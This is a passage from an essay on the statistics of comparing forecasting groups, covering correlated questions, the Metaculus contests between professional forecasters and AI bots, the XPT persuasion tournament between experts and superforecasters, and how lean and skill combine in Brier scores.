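The calculation so far assumes that the questions are unrelated. Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. The answers were related because they all depended on how far the virus spread. Getting all 15 right therefore shows less skill than getting 15 unrelated questions right.

This problem is severe for questions about AI. One unexpectedly good language model can raise the best scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks within months, and increase AI companies' revenue. A group that expected fast progress then wins every question about those scores and revenues by being right about one thing.

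Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of questions in each related cluster, and *r* is the correlation between the score differences on two questions from the same cluster. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would carry the same information. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 38 questions carry as much information as about ten unrelated ones.

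| Questions | Detectable gap if unrelated | Detectable gap in clusters of ten, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 441 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,632 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Adding questions on the same topic soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, ten questions on one topic provide as much information as 2.7 unrelated ones, and a hundred provide as much as 3.3, which is the limit however many are added. Organisers with room for more questions should add them on new topics.

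In the formula, *r* measures how strongly the *difference* between the groups' scores is correlated across questions in the same cluster. If the groups agree about language models, a surprise there worsens both scores equally and has little effect on the comparison. If one group is more bullish on every language-model question, *r* will be high. Thirty-eight questions are too few to estimate *r* well, so it makes sense to try several values. With clusters of ten, 38 questions are equivalent to about 20 independent questions if *r* is 0.1 and about seven if it is 0.5.

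Metaculus took a simpler approach in 2024 and gave related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* logically related ones got a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Three related questions together counted as 1.5 questions, and 64 counted as about six. Weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th on the leaderboard, partly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted half as much. Metaculus acknowledged that the weights were partly subjective, but thought they were much better than treating all questions as independent.

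### Bootstraps, clusters and models

The most common way to test a difference is to bootstrap over questions. Alur and colleagues calculated the difference in Brier score on each question, then shifted the differences to average zero, as if the two forecasters were equally good. They drew 10,000 random samples from the shifted differences, with repeats allowed, and averaged each one. The p-value is the share of those averages at least as far from zero as the original average, so a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

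Bootstrapping works poorly with very few questions, because it can only reuse the differences in the data. One bot in Metaculus's 2024 data had five weighted questions. A t-test, the standard textbook method, gave a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gap) from −115 to 130 points. Bootstrapping gave −4 to 10, which is far too narrow for five questions.

An ordinary bootstrap also treats related questions as independent. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its tests do this and may therefore overstate confidence, but suggests that the variety of its topics reduces the problem. A contest only about AI has less variety, so the problem is likely to be worse.

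Analysts can account for the links between questions on the same topic by clustering, which means resampling whole topics instead of single questions or using a standard error that allows for those links. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* also uses a wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly keeps or reverses the sign of all the differences in a cluster together. If the groups are equally good, the real result should look like a typical result of these reversals. With four topics there are only 16 patterns of signs, and each pattern is as extreme as its reverse, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125. Even if one group won every question in all four topics, the result would not reach the 5% level, which requires at least six topics.

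A mixed-effects model uses individual forecasts instead of group medians. It treats each score as the sum of an average group effect and random effects for the person, question and topic. It handles skipped questions well. But 200 people answering 38 questions produce 7,600 scores, and a carelessly specified model will count these as 7,600 separate pieces of evidence about the gap between groups. To avoid that, the analyst has to let the gap vary across questions and topics. The uncertainty then depends mostly on the number of questions and topics again.

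Item response models come from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a person gets a question right is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Versions for probability forecasts replace "right" with a measure of accuracy. These models are useful when people have answered different questions, since they adjust for difficulty and give more weight to informative questions. They usually assume, though, that a person's results on different questions are unrelated once ability is taken into account. Ten questions that all turned on the same AI breakthrough would look like ten separate signs of ability.

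For comparing two groups on AI questions, clustering by topic is the best main analysis, provided the organisers define the topics before they see the outcomes. The two kinds of model are better for finding where a gap comes from.

### Six contests between professionals and AI systems

Metaculus has provided one of the best-documented examples of the same comparison run repeatedly. In a series now called FutureEval, ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen mainly for their records on the site, have competed with AI forecasting bots six times since 2024. The questions cover politics, economics, sport, technology and much else. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of the best bots, usually nine or ten, from their results on questions that the Pros don't answer, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts on about a hundred questions that both answer. On a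 yes/no question the Pros' lead is

100 × ln(Pros' probability for what happened / bots' probability for what happened)

which is 100 times the difference between the two log scores. These are the first five results:

| Contest | Shared questions | Pros' average lead | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 113 (weighted) | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | 96 (weighted) | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 | 0.079 |
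| January–March 2025 | Up to 100 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 | 0.001 (one-sided) |
| April–June 2025 | 93 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 | 0.247 (one-sided) |

A one-sided test checks only whether the Pros were better, and when they come out ahead, its p-value is half that of a two-sided test. The spring 2026 p-value would be about 0.49 with the kind of test used in the first two rows.

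A hundred questions were enough to detect a lead of 20 points but not to track changes from one season to the next. When the lead over bots fell from 11.3 to 8.9 points, Metaculus announced that bots were closing the gap, though it noted that the change was not significant. The lead then rose to 17.7 points in a contest that, as Wilson and Bash explain, also introduced numerical and multiple-choice questions. After that, it rose to 20 points. Metaculus later pointed out that the true lead could have been about 15 points throughout.

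The fall to 1.25 points in spring 2026, however, is about four times its standard error, much too large to attribute to luck in the questions. The bots had also changed by then, with most of the best ones running on newer models.

That spring the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, according to Metaculus. If the questions were unrelated, two evenly matched teams would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time, so a test that counted wins would have found a significant difference. The test on average scores did not, because many of the bots' wins were larger. Average scores are the better guide to accuracy, since a team can win most questions by being slightly overconfident and then lose heavily on the rest. Organisers should choose the test in advance, as with the scoring rule.

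### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead shrank to 0.26 points in summer 2026, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this big 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good, because many other gaps would have the same p-value in a small enough contest.

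These two numbers imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer result is therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.6 points for the Pros to a lead of about 6 for the bots. A true lead would have had to be about 9 points for the contest to have an 80% chance of detecting it. According to Metaculus, forecasters lose roughly that much if they randomly answer 30% or 70% when the true chance is 50%. Much smaller differences would matter to anyone choosing whose forecasts to use.

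One reader of the autumn 2024 report described making this mistake. The reader skimmed that the Pros were better "but not with statistical significance" and took it to mean that the bots were almost as good, then noticed that a study with a single question could have reported the same thing. Claims of parity on other tests need the same care. de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems' parity with skilled forecasters on ForecastBench means the two are statistically indistinguishable.

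To show that two groups are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider too small to matter. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first group is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that the second group is. Both tests must succeed, which in practice means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

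Suppose Metaculus had chosen an equivalence margin of 5 points in advance. A forecaster loses about that much by answering 35% or 65% at random to toss-ups. The 90% interval for the Pros' lead in spring 2026 runs from about −1.8 to 4.3 points, which is within the margin, so that contest would have shown the teams to be equivalent. The summer interval runs from about −5.0 to 5.5, so that contest would not have. The spring contest is therefore better evidence that the teams are close, even though its gap was larger. With a margin of 3 points, neither contest would have shown equivalence.

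Showing that two groups score within a given margin of each other takes even more questions than detecting a difference of that size. With the standard deviation of 0.15 from the power calculation, an 80% chance of showing that two equally good groups are within 0.02 of each other in Brier score requires about 480 unrelated questions. A margin of 0.01 requires about 1,930. With only the 38 resolved XPT questions, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is about 0.07.

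Once the results are in, it is useful to calculate how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the size observed, a figure that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for designing benchmarks. Detecting a lead the size of the Pros' 1.25 points in the spring would take about 1,650 questions, or some 17 contests like that one. This figure is more useful than the test's power for the observed gap, which adds nothing to the p-value.

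### The cost of testing many subgroups

Researchers want to know whether experts do better on technical questions and superforecasters on political ones, or whether the answer depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. Metaculus illustrates the problem with 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three will land heads every time, and someone who looked only at those three would think them biased.

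After the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus tested whether any of 33 features of the bots, such as which AI model they used, were linked to accuracy. Four had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce one or two on average. None was significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The study of video-game matches uses it for comparisons across leagues. *Sample More, Reflect Less* uses the Holm–Bonferroni version for its seven methods. This version compares the smallest p-value with 5%/7, the next with 5%/6 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni's does and misses fewer real differences.

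Detecting a gap of 0.02 in each of ten topics takes about 750 unrelated questions per topic with Bonferroni's adjustment, or 7,500 in total, compared with 441 per topic without it. Splitting 38 questions across ten topics leaves about four per topic, enough to detect only gaps of about 0.27 or more.

Many subgroup claims compare two gaps, such as the claim that experts' advantage is larger on technical questions than on political ones. To support that claim, the analyst has to test the difference between the two gaps. It isn't enough that experts are significantly ahead on technical questions and that there is no significant gap on political ones. With the questions split evenly, detecting a 0.02 difference between the two gaps takes about 1,760 questions, four times as many as detecting an overall gap of 0.02.

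Metaculus planned one main comparison, between the team of top bots and the Pros, and treated everything else as context. The smaller results can still suggest what to look for next time. The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in early 2025, when Metaculus introduced that format, and again in the next contest, where they trailed by 32.9 points on 17 questions. The same format was their worst in spring 2026, when they trailed by 5 points on nine questions. None of these results is strong evidence alone, but a weakness that recurs on new questions is more believable than one found by searching a single set.

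## A tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued with each other

The XPT's organisers brought experts and superforecasters together to find out whether either group could persuade the other. The tournament is therefore good evidence about persuasion but a rather awkward test of which group forecasts better, because even hundreds of resolved questions can't show what each group knows on its own once it has heard what the other thinks.

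### The four stages

The XPT had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams, writing about its questions on biological risk, count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's posts, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reverses the two numbers. The first count must be right, because Peter McCluskey (2023), a superforecaster who took part, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 88 superforecasters answered the question about human extinction from AI.

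| Stage | What participants did | Whose forecasts they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast alone and wrote down their reasons | Nobody else's in the tournament |
| 2 | Joined a team drawn from their own group, discussed and updated | Teammates from their own group |
| 3 | Joined a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, argued and updated | Teammates from both groups |
| 4 | Read other teams' summaries and settled on final forecasts | Their own team's, plus the other teams' summaries |

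The summaries were "wikis", shared pages where each team gave the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for a higher or lower one, and its main disagreements. Nobody saw the whole tournament, and McCluskey was aware of only a small fraction of the participants. McCluskey counted 59 questions and the institute counted 172, presumably because many questions covered several dates. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions.

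The organizers excluded one topic from the discussions, how a pathogen might kill everyone, because detailed arguments about it could inspire someone to try it. Participants answered questions on that topic only in private surveys before and after the tournament.

### Rewards for accuracy and for persuasion

According to McCluskey, questions that would resolve by 2030 had a fairly standard scoring rule. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains how this is meant to work. Organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median. If the teams can't collude, and each expects the other to think hard about the question, their best strategy is to do the same and report their answer.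 Forecasters then get feedback within days, without waiting decades for the question to resolve.

The XPT compared each long-run forecast with the median of participants whom the forecaster had not interacted with, so teammates couldn't earn the reward by agreeing on a number. McCluskey still worried that this reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. For example, someone who has good private reasons to believe 20% but expects everyone else to say 3% has an incentive to answer 3%. This is a problem for the forecasts about 2100, but it doesn't affect the accuracy results so far, because the questions that have resolved were all scored under the ordinary rule.

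According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Paying for persuasion alone would have rewarded clever rhetoric even when it was wrong, so the organisers wanted explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It is hard to say how much difference the money made. McCluskey recalls some kind of reward for influential comments but took little notice of it.

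### Parity across 38 questions

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. The institute also surveyed educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

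A domain expert in these results is someone forecasting in their own field, so a nuclear specialist counted as a domain expert on nuclear questions but not on AI. Two analysts sorted the experts by field, using their publications and work histories, and a third person settled any disagreements. Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists. On the question about extinction from AI, 27 domain experts and 44 experts from other fields answered, so a median of all the experts would mostly have reflected the views of specialists in other fields.

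Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple baselines, but group medians did better. A middling forecaster would rise to roughly the 84th percentile by using a median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", and no evidence that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

### Four outcomes in AI

The groups were much further apart on AI. The institute reports the probabilities that each gave to four outcomes that happened:

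| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

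If we treat each of the four outcomes as a yes/no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts did better on all four questions, but someone who answered 50% every time would easily have beaten both groups.

These results are compatible with overall parity because they cover only four questions. Superforecasters could offset an average Brier score deficit of 0.24 on those four by leading by 0.028 on each of the other 34. They made up some of the deficit on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

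Climate experts and AI experts are different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did. The experts were right to expect this for AI but wrong to expect it for hydrogen and carbon capture. The four AI outcomes also depended heavily on the same burst of progress in language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

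### Before the argument or after it?

The meaning of parity depends on which forecasts the institute scored. Stage-one forecasts would show what each group knew on its own, while final forecasts would show what each believed after months of contact with the other. The institute's summaries of the accuracy study don't specify the stage. Its post on biological risk uses medians from the final stage, so the accuracy study may well have used final forecasts too. The safest interpretation is parity between two groups that had already talked to each other.

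The institute has made the raw data public, so anyone can score the stage-one forecasts on the same 38 questions and check whether the groups were already equally accurate before they met. If they were, the debate can't explain the parity.

### How exposure shrinks a gap

Suppose two groups start *d* percentage points apart, and each moves a share *k* of the way towards the other's starting forecast. Then

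New gap = (1 − 2*k*) × *d*

If experts say 70% and superforecasters say 50%, the gap is 20 points. With *k* = 0.2, the experts drop to 66%, the superforecasters rise to 54%, and the gap is 12 points. A second round with the same *k* would leave a gap of about 7 points, and a third about 4.

The gap in Brier scores shrinks by the same factor. If the event happens, the experts' lead falls from 0.16 to 0.096. This doesn't by itself make a difference between the groups harder to detect. If both groups move by the same share on every question, the random variation in the score differences shrinks along with the average difference, so the organisers need no more questions than before. In practice, people move on some questions and not on others, which adds noise. A lead of 0.03 also becomes one of 0.018, which the organisers could mistake for equivalence if they had chosen a margin of 0.02.

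The formula can also be used to calculate the initial gap from the final one. Domain experts and superforecasters were 14.9 points apart on average on the four AI outcomes. If those were final forecasts, and each group had moved 10% of the way towards the other, they would have started 18.6 points apart.

Talking also affects each group's combined forecast, because discussion makes people's errors more alike and averaging then cancels less of them. If personal errors have a standard deviation of *s*, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

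*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

leaving aside any error that the whole group shared from the start. Take 20 people whose personal errors are 30 points and unrelated. Their average is typically off by about 7 points. Now suppose that discussion cuts everyone's error to 24 points but creates a correlation of 0.2. Every individual has become more accurate, yet the average is now off by about 12 points.

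Some of this probably happened in the XPT. One biology expert later recalled going with what everyone else was predicting on AI because they had little to add. That is sensible for someone outside the field, but such a forecast adds hardly any information to the median.

### When the influence runs one way

Groups can influence each other without meeting. AI researchers have published surveys of their own forecasts, which superforecasters can read, but researchers can't as easily look up superforecasters' forecasts on the same questions. If only one group moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the other, a gap of *d* shrinks to (1 − *k*) × *d*, so *k* = 0.2 reduces a 20-point gap to 16 points.

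If only one group sees the other's forecasts, that can change which group wins. Suppose experts typically miss the best possible probability by 20 points and superforecasters by 25, and their errors are unrelated. Superforecasters who read the experts' forecasts and move halfway towards them will miss by only about 16 points, which beats the experts. A decision maker would then do better to use the superforecasters' forecasts, but the experts were still needed, because the superforecasters would have lost without them.

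The number of people on each side of a mixed team also affects how far each side moves. On an optional question about the computing power used in AI experiments, McCluskey counted 33 superforecasters, two domain experts and five other experts. If all 40 were on one team and the two sides started 20 points apart, the team's average would be close to the superforecasters' view. If everyone then moved a fifth of the way towards that average, the experts would move 3.3 points and the superforecasters only 0.7. It would look as though the superforecasters had the better arguments, even though the difference came entirely from their majority. McCluskey suspected that the imbalance in the XPT put mild peer pressure on the domain experts' position.

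Shared briefing papers can push everyone in the same direction before the first forecast. The XPT's material on extinction from AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Keeping the first round private doesn't prevent this, because everyone has read the same list. But the list can't have determined the forecasts by itself, since domain experts ended up at 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters at 0.38%.

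### How far the forecasts moved

The institute concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side changed the other's views much during four months of discussion.

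McCluskey saw a little more movement in the report's figures. Domain experts and superforecasters moved somewhat closer on the risk from AI, but only because the domain experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also became more sceptical, which on its own would have widened the gap. People who studied existential risk in general showed no clear pattern.

These results are mostly about the distant future, where the groups disagreed most, and the debate may still have changed forecasts on shorter-run questions. The groups agreed much more about nearer-term AI outcomes, so a modest shift could close a larger share of the gap. For example, McCluskey reports that the domain experts' forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages. McCluskey also reports that the eventual forecasts for 2030 were $100 million from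 people sceptical of AI risk and $156 million from those concerned about it.

A study that scored only the final forecasts would find almost no difference between the groups on that question and miss the enormous difference between their earlier forecasts. The experts also seem to have moved in the wrong direction. By 2023, with seven years left in the forecast period, McCluskey had seen an estimate that Anthropic would spend as much as $150 million on its next model.

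Many experts dropped out during the tournament, and so few domain experts answered some of the optional questions that a median could jump because different people answered later. To tell whether forecasters changed their minds, analysts need to follow the same people throughout. The institute did this for its surveys on pathogens, which 14 experts on biological risk completed before the tournament and seven completed afterwards. The changes it reported also appeared among people who completed both surveys.

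Those surveys covered the questions that participants weren't supposed to discuss, and the forecasts still changed. Participants had debated related subjects such as bioweapons in the meantime, so the surveys are not a clean control. But they are a reason not to credit every change in the XPT to arguments about the question itself.

### A longer debate about one disagreement

One objection to the XPT is that participants had too many questions to argue properly about any of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 on a single topic, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, spent eight weeks debating with eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic worked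 for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The concerned group's median started at 25% and ended at 20%, while the sceptics' started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. In percentage points, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way across the gap and the sceptics hardly moved. That comparison is a bit unfair to the sceptics, whose shift was sizeable in relative terms. Any claim about who persuaded whom depends on the scale, because in log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)), which treats small probabilities more evenly, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way and the sceptics about 3%.

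The debate may not have caused even these shifts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The project had no control group that kept forecasting without debating, so nobody can say how far the medians would have moved without the debate.

In the follow-up, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes it less likely that they failed to agree because they misunderstood each other. Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects, says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that there is no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100. He may be right, but the organisers had recruited people for holding opposite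 views, and such people are probably harder to persuade than a typical expert or superforecaster.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The journal article suggests that participants may have been looking for support for what they already believed, since careful reasoners who pooled their evidence should have moved closer together. People are more tempted to reason this way when their forecasts are unlikely to embarrass them soon. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

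A more charitable possibility is that people who have already read the best arguments on the other side learn little from hearing them again, and so have no reason to change their minds. That could be true of many specialists in AI risk, but it fits the superforecasters less well. McCluskey met many who suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. McCluskey's main success was with a person who thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they began to think the problem might be solvable.

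Participants also complained about the format. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and McCluskey thought discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks. To find new comments, participants had to check many separate pages. Three others commented in replies to the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Their team had about a dozen mostly anonymous members, and they thought three to five would have worked better. Another said asynchronous comments had never changed their mind, though conversations often had. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

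However, an expert who replied to McCluskey's account recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk, partly by raising points they hadn't considered and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. All these accounts are useful for suggesting what to change, but they are a poor guide to how common each problem was, because they come from people who cared enough to write about the tournament afterwards.

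So the lack of persuasion in the XPT is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that these participants barely persuaded each other under these conditions. In a livelier format they might have persuaded each other more, but their final forecasts would then have been even less independent.

### Experiments on teams and social influence

The XPT can't show whether talking makes forecasts better, because everyone went through the same stages in the same order. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to talk or not to talk. The best evidence from forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which found a gain of roughly 10% for teams and prediction markets. But those teams shared information about geopolitical questions that would resolve within months, and they got regular feedback on their scores.

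Experiments on simpler tasks have found that influence can help or harm a crowd's judgment. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about subjects such as Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's answers between rounds. Seeing the answers made the estimates more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group as a whole more accurate.

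Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), which had more than a thousand participants. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor estimates tended to revise them more than people with good estimates did. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's view, whether it was right or wrong.

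A mixed team of experts and superforecasters could resemble either kind of network. The exchange helps if the people who know least about a question defer to those who know most, but it may not if they defer to the majority or to the most fluent writer. McCluskey guessed that superforecasters were the more persuasive side in the XPT because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. That skill is valuable, but it isn't the same as knowing more about AI. People in these two experiments exchanged numbers rather than arguments, over minutes rather than months, so the results are only a rough guide to a long debate.

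### Private forecasts first, then discussion

Letting the groups talk may produce better forecasts. It also tests the arguments, since an expert who can't defend a forecast to an intelligent outsider may have little basis for it. And it exposes misunderstandings that would otherwise look like differences of opinion. On a question about extinction from causes other than humans, McCluskey raised one forecast from 0.01% to 2% after someone suggested alien invasion and the organisers confirmed that it would count. Without that exchange, differences between forecasts on the question would have partly reflected differences in how people had read it.

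Organisers should collect private forecasts before any discussion, because once people have seen what the other side thinks, they can't reliably say what they would have answered otherwise. A private round takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from talking afterwards. A test of which group forecasts better should therefore use the first private forecasts as its main result and report the forecasts made after discussion separately. Organisers should settle any doubts about what the questions mean before the first round, and leave other people's estimates out of the briefing papers.

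Scoring both rounds also helps to explain a tie, because final scores alone can't show how the groups drew level. If experts lead in the first round and superforecasters catch up by improving their scores, the experts probably taught them something useful. If the gap closes only because the experts' scores got worse, the experts were persuaded to discard useful information.

### A design that randomises exposure

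Forecasts can change between the two rounds because of events outside the debate, such as the release of a new AI model. To isolate the effect of the debate, organisers need to choose at random who hears which arguments.

Randomising topics within teams takes fewer people than assigning some teams to debate and others to work in silence. With about a dozen people on a team, the XPT's 169 participants would make 14 teams, which is only three or four for each of four conditions. In the within-team design, everyone first makes private forecasts on every question. Each mixed team then debates a randomly chosen half of the topics and sees nothing from the other group on the rest. On the last day, everyone updates all their forecasts. News affects forecasts on debated and undebated topics alike, so any extra movement on the debated ones is due to the debate.

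The organisers should assign whole topics instead of single questions, because an argument about one mathematics benchmark will change people's minds about the next. Some spillover will remain, since a person who becomes more optimistic about language models may also become more optimistic about robots. This would make the effect of debate look smaller than it is. The organisers could measure the spillover by including a few teams that debate nothing.

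In another condition, organisers could show participants the other group's median forecast without any reasons. If that changes their forecasts as much as a full debate does, they are probably deferring to the number rather than responding to the arguments. Organisers could also randomly assign some teams a majority of experts and others a majority of superforecasters, to find out how much of the persuasion comes from being outnumbered.

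The people who stay in the tournament may be the ones who enjoyed the argument or were winning it, so the main analysis should include everyone who made a first forecast, carrying that forecast forward for anyone who left. On the day the tournament closed, the organisers could measure how far the debate had moved each group's forecasts. They could not tell whether the debate had made those forecasts more accurate until the questions resolved.

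## Contests on AI benchmark scores: separating a lean from skill

Making first forecasts privately keeps the groups independent, but a group that leans towards predicting fast progress can still win without knowing which advances are coming. This lean matters most in contests on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI systems, because scores on many benchmarks rise together.

### Ten questions with two possible winners

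Suppose two groups forecast ten possible advances in AI. Group A gives each of them 70%. Group B gives 40% to the advances that later happen and 10% to the rest. B can tell the advances apart perfectly and A can't do it at all, but the Brier scores don't always favour B:

| | Group A | Group B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten happen | 0.21 | 0.255 | A |
| Three of the ten happen | 0.37 | 0.115 | B |

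A wins whenever more than 64% of the advances happen. B's forecasts implied about three advances and seven happened, so A deserved to win. But the win doesn't show that A knows more about which advances are coming.

To see where the scores come from, word every question so that "yes" means faster progress. Let *f* be the forecast and *o* the outcome. Then

Brier score = Var(*o*) + (mean *f* − mean *o*)² + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*f*, *o*)

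This follows because an average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Var(*o*) is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it can't affect who wins. The squared term is the error due to a lean, and it is zero when the average forecast matches the share of events that happen. Var(*f*) adds to the error when forecasts differ between questions, and the covariance term reduces it when forecasts are higher for the events that happen.

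| | A, seven happen | B, seven happen | A, three happen | B, three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Var(*o*) | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Cost of the lean | 0 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.012 |
| Var(*f*) | 0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 |
| −2 Cov(*f*, *o*) | 0 | −0.126 | 0 | −0.126 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.255 | 0.370 | 0.115 |

B's discrimination improves its score by 0.107 in both cases, and only the penalty for the lean changes. Without that penalty, B would win with a score of 0.103 against 0.21, however fast AI advanced. An analyst can report this adjusted score alongside the ordinary one, but the adjustment relies on hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand whether three advances would happen or seven.

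The wording rule is essential. Suppose Group A gives each of the ten advances a 70% chance and all ten happen, but the organisers had worded five questions as "Will AI fail to do this?" A would then say 70% to five questions that resolve "yes" and 30% to five that resolve "no". Its Brier score would be 0.09 with either wording, but the mixed wording would make A seem to have perfect discrimination and no lean.

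The formula also can't measure discrimination when every event happens, because the covariance is then zero. This applies to the four AI outcomes on which experts beat superforecasters in the XPT, all of which happened.

### Bias, information and noise

Some of the variation in a group's forecasts is useful and some is random. Let *b* be the group's average forecast for events that happened minus its average for events that didn't. The score can then be rewritten as

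Brier score = (mean *f* − mean *o*)² + Var(*o*) × (1 − *b*)² + leftover variance

The three parts are bias, missing information and noise. Group A's *b* is 0 and group B's is 0.3, and neither has any noise. If B's forecasts also jumped up or down by 10 points at random, its score would worsen by 0.01.

The BIN model (bias, information and noise), which Satopää and colleagues developed for geopolitical forecasts, makes a similar but more elaborate split. It assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity, the sum of everything relevant, crosses a threshold. Each forecaster sees a distorted version of that quantity. Bias is a constant shift in what the forecaster sees, information is the part that varies with the hidden quantity, and noise is the part that varies independently of it.

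The split is useful because the three faults have different remedies. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise. A decision maker who knows a group's bias in advance can remove most of it with a single adjustment to all the group's forecasts. But no calculation can supply missing information. So a decision maker who knew that B was always too cautious would do better with B's adjusted forecasts than with A's.

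A group's bias is hard to know in advance. Bias/information/noise models usually treat each question as separate evidence. If one burst of AI progress decides thirty questions, such a model can measure a group's bias during that burst quite precisely, but that measurement is little help in predicting the group's bias over the next few years.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

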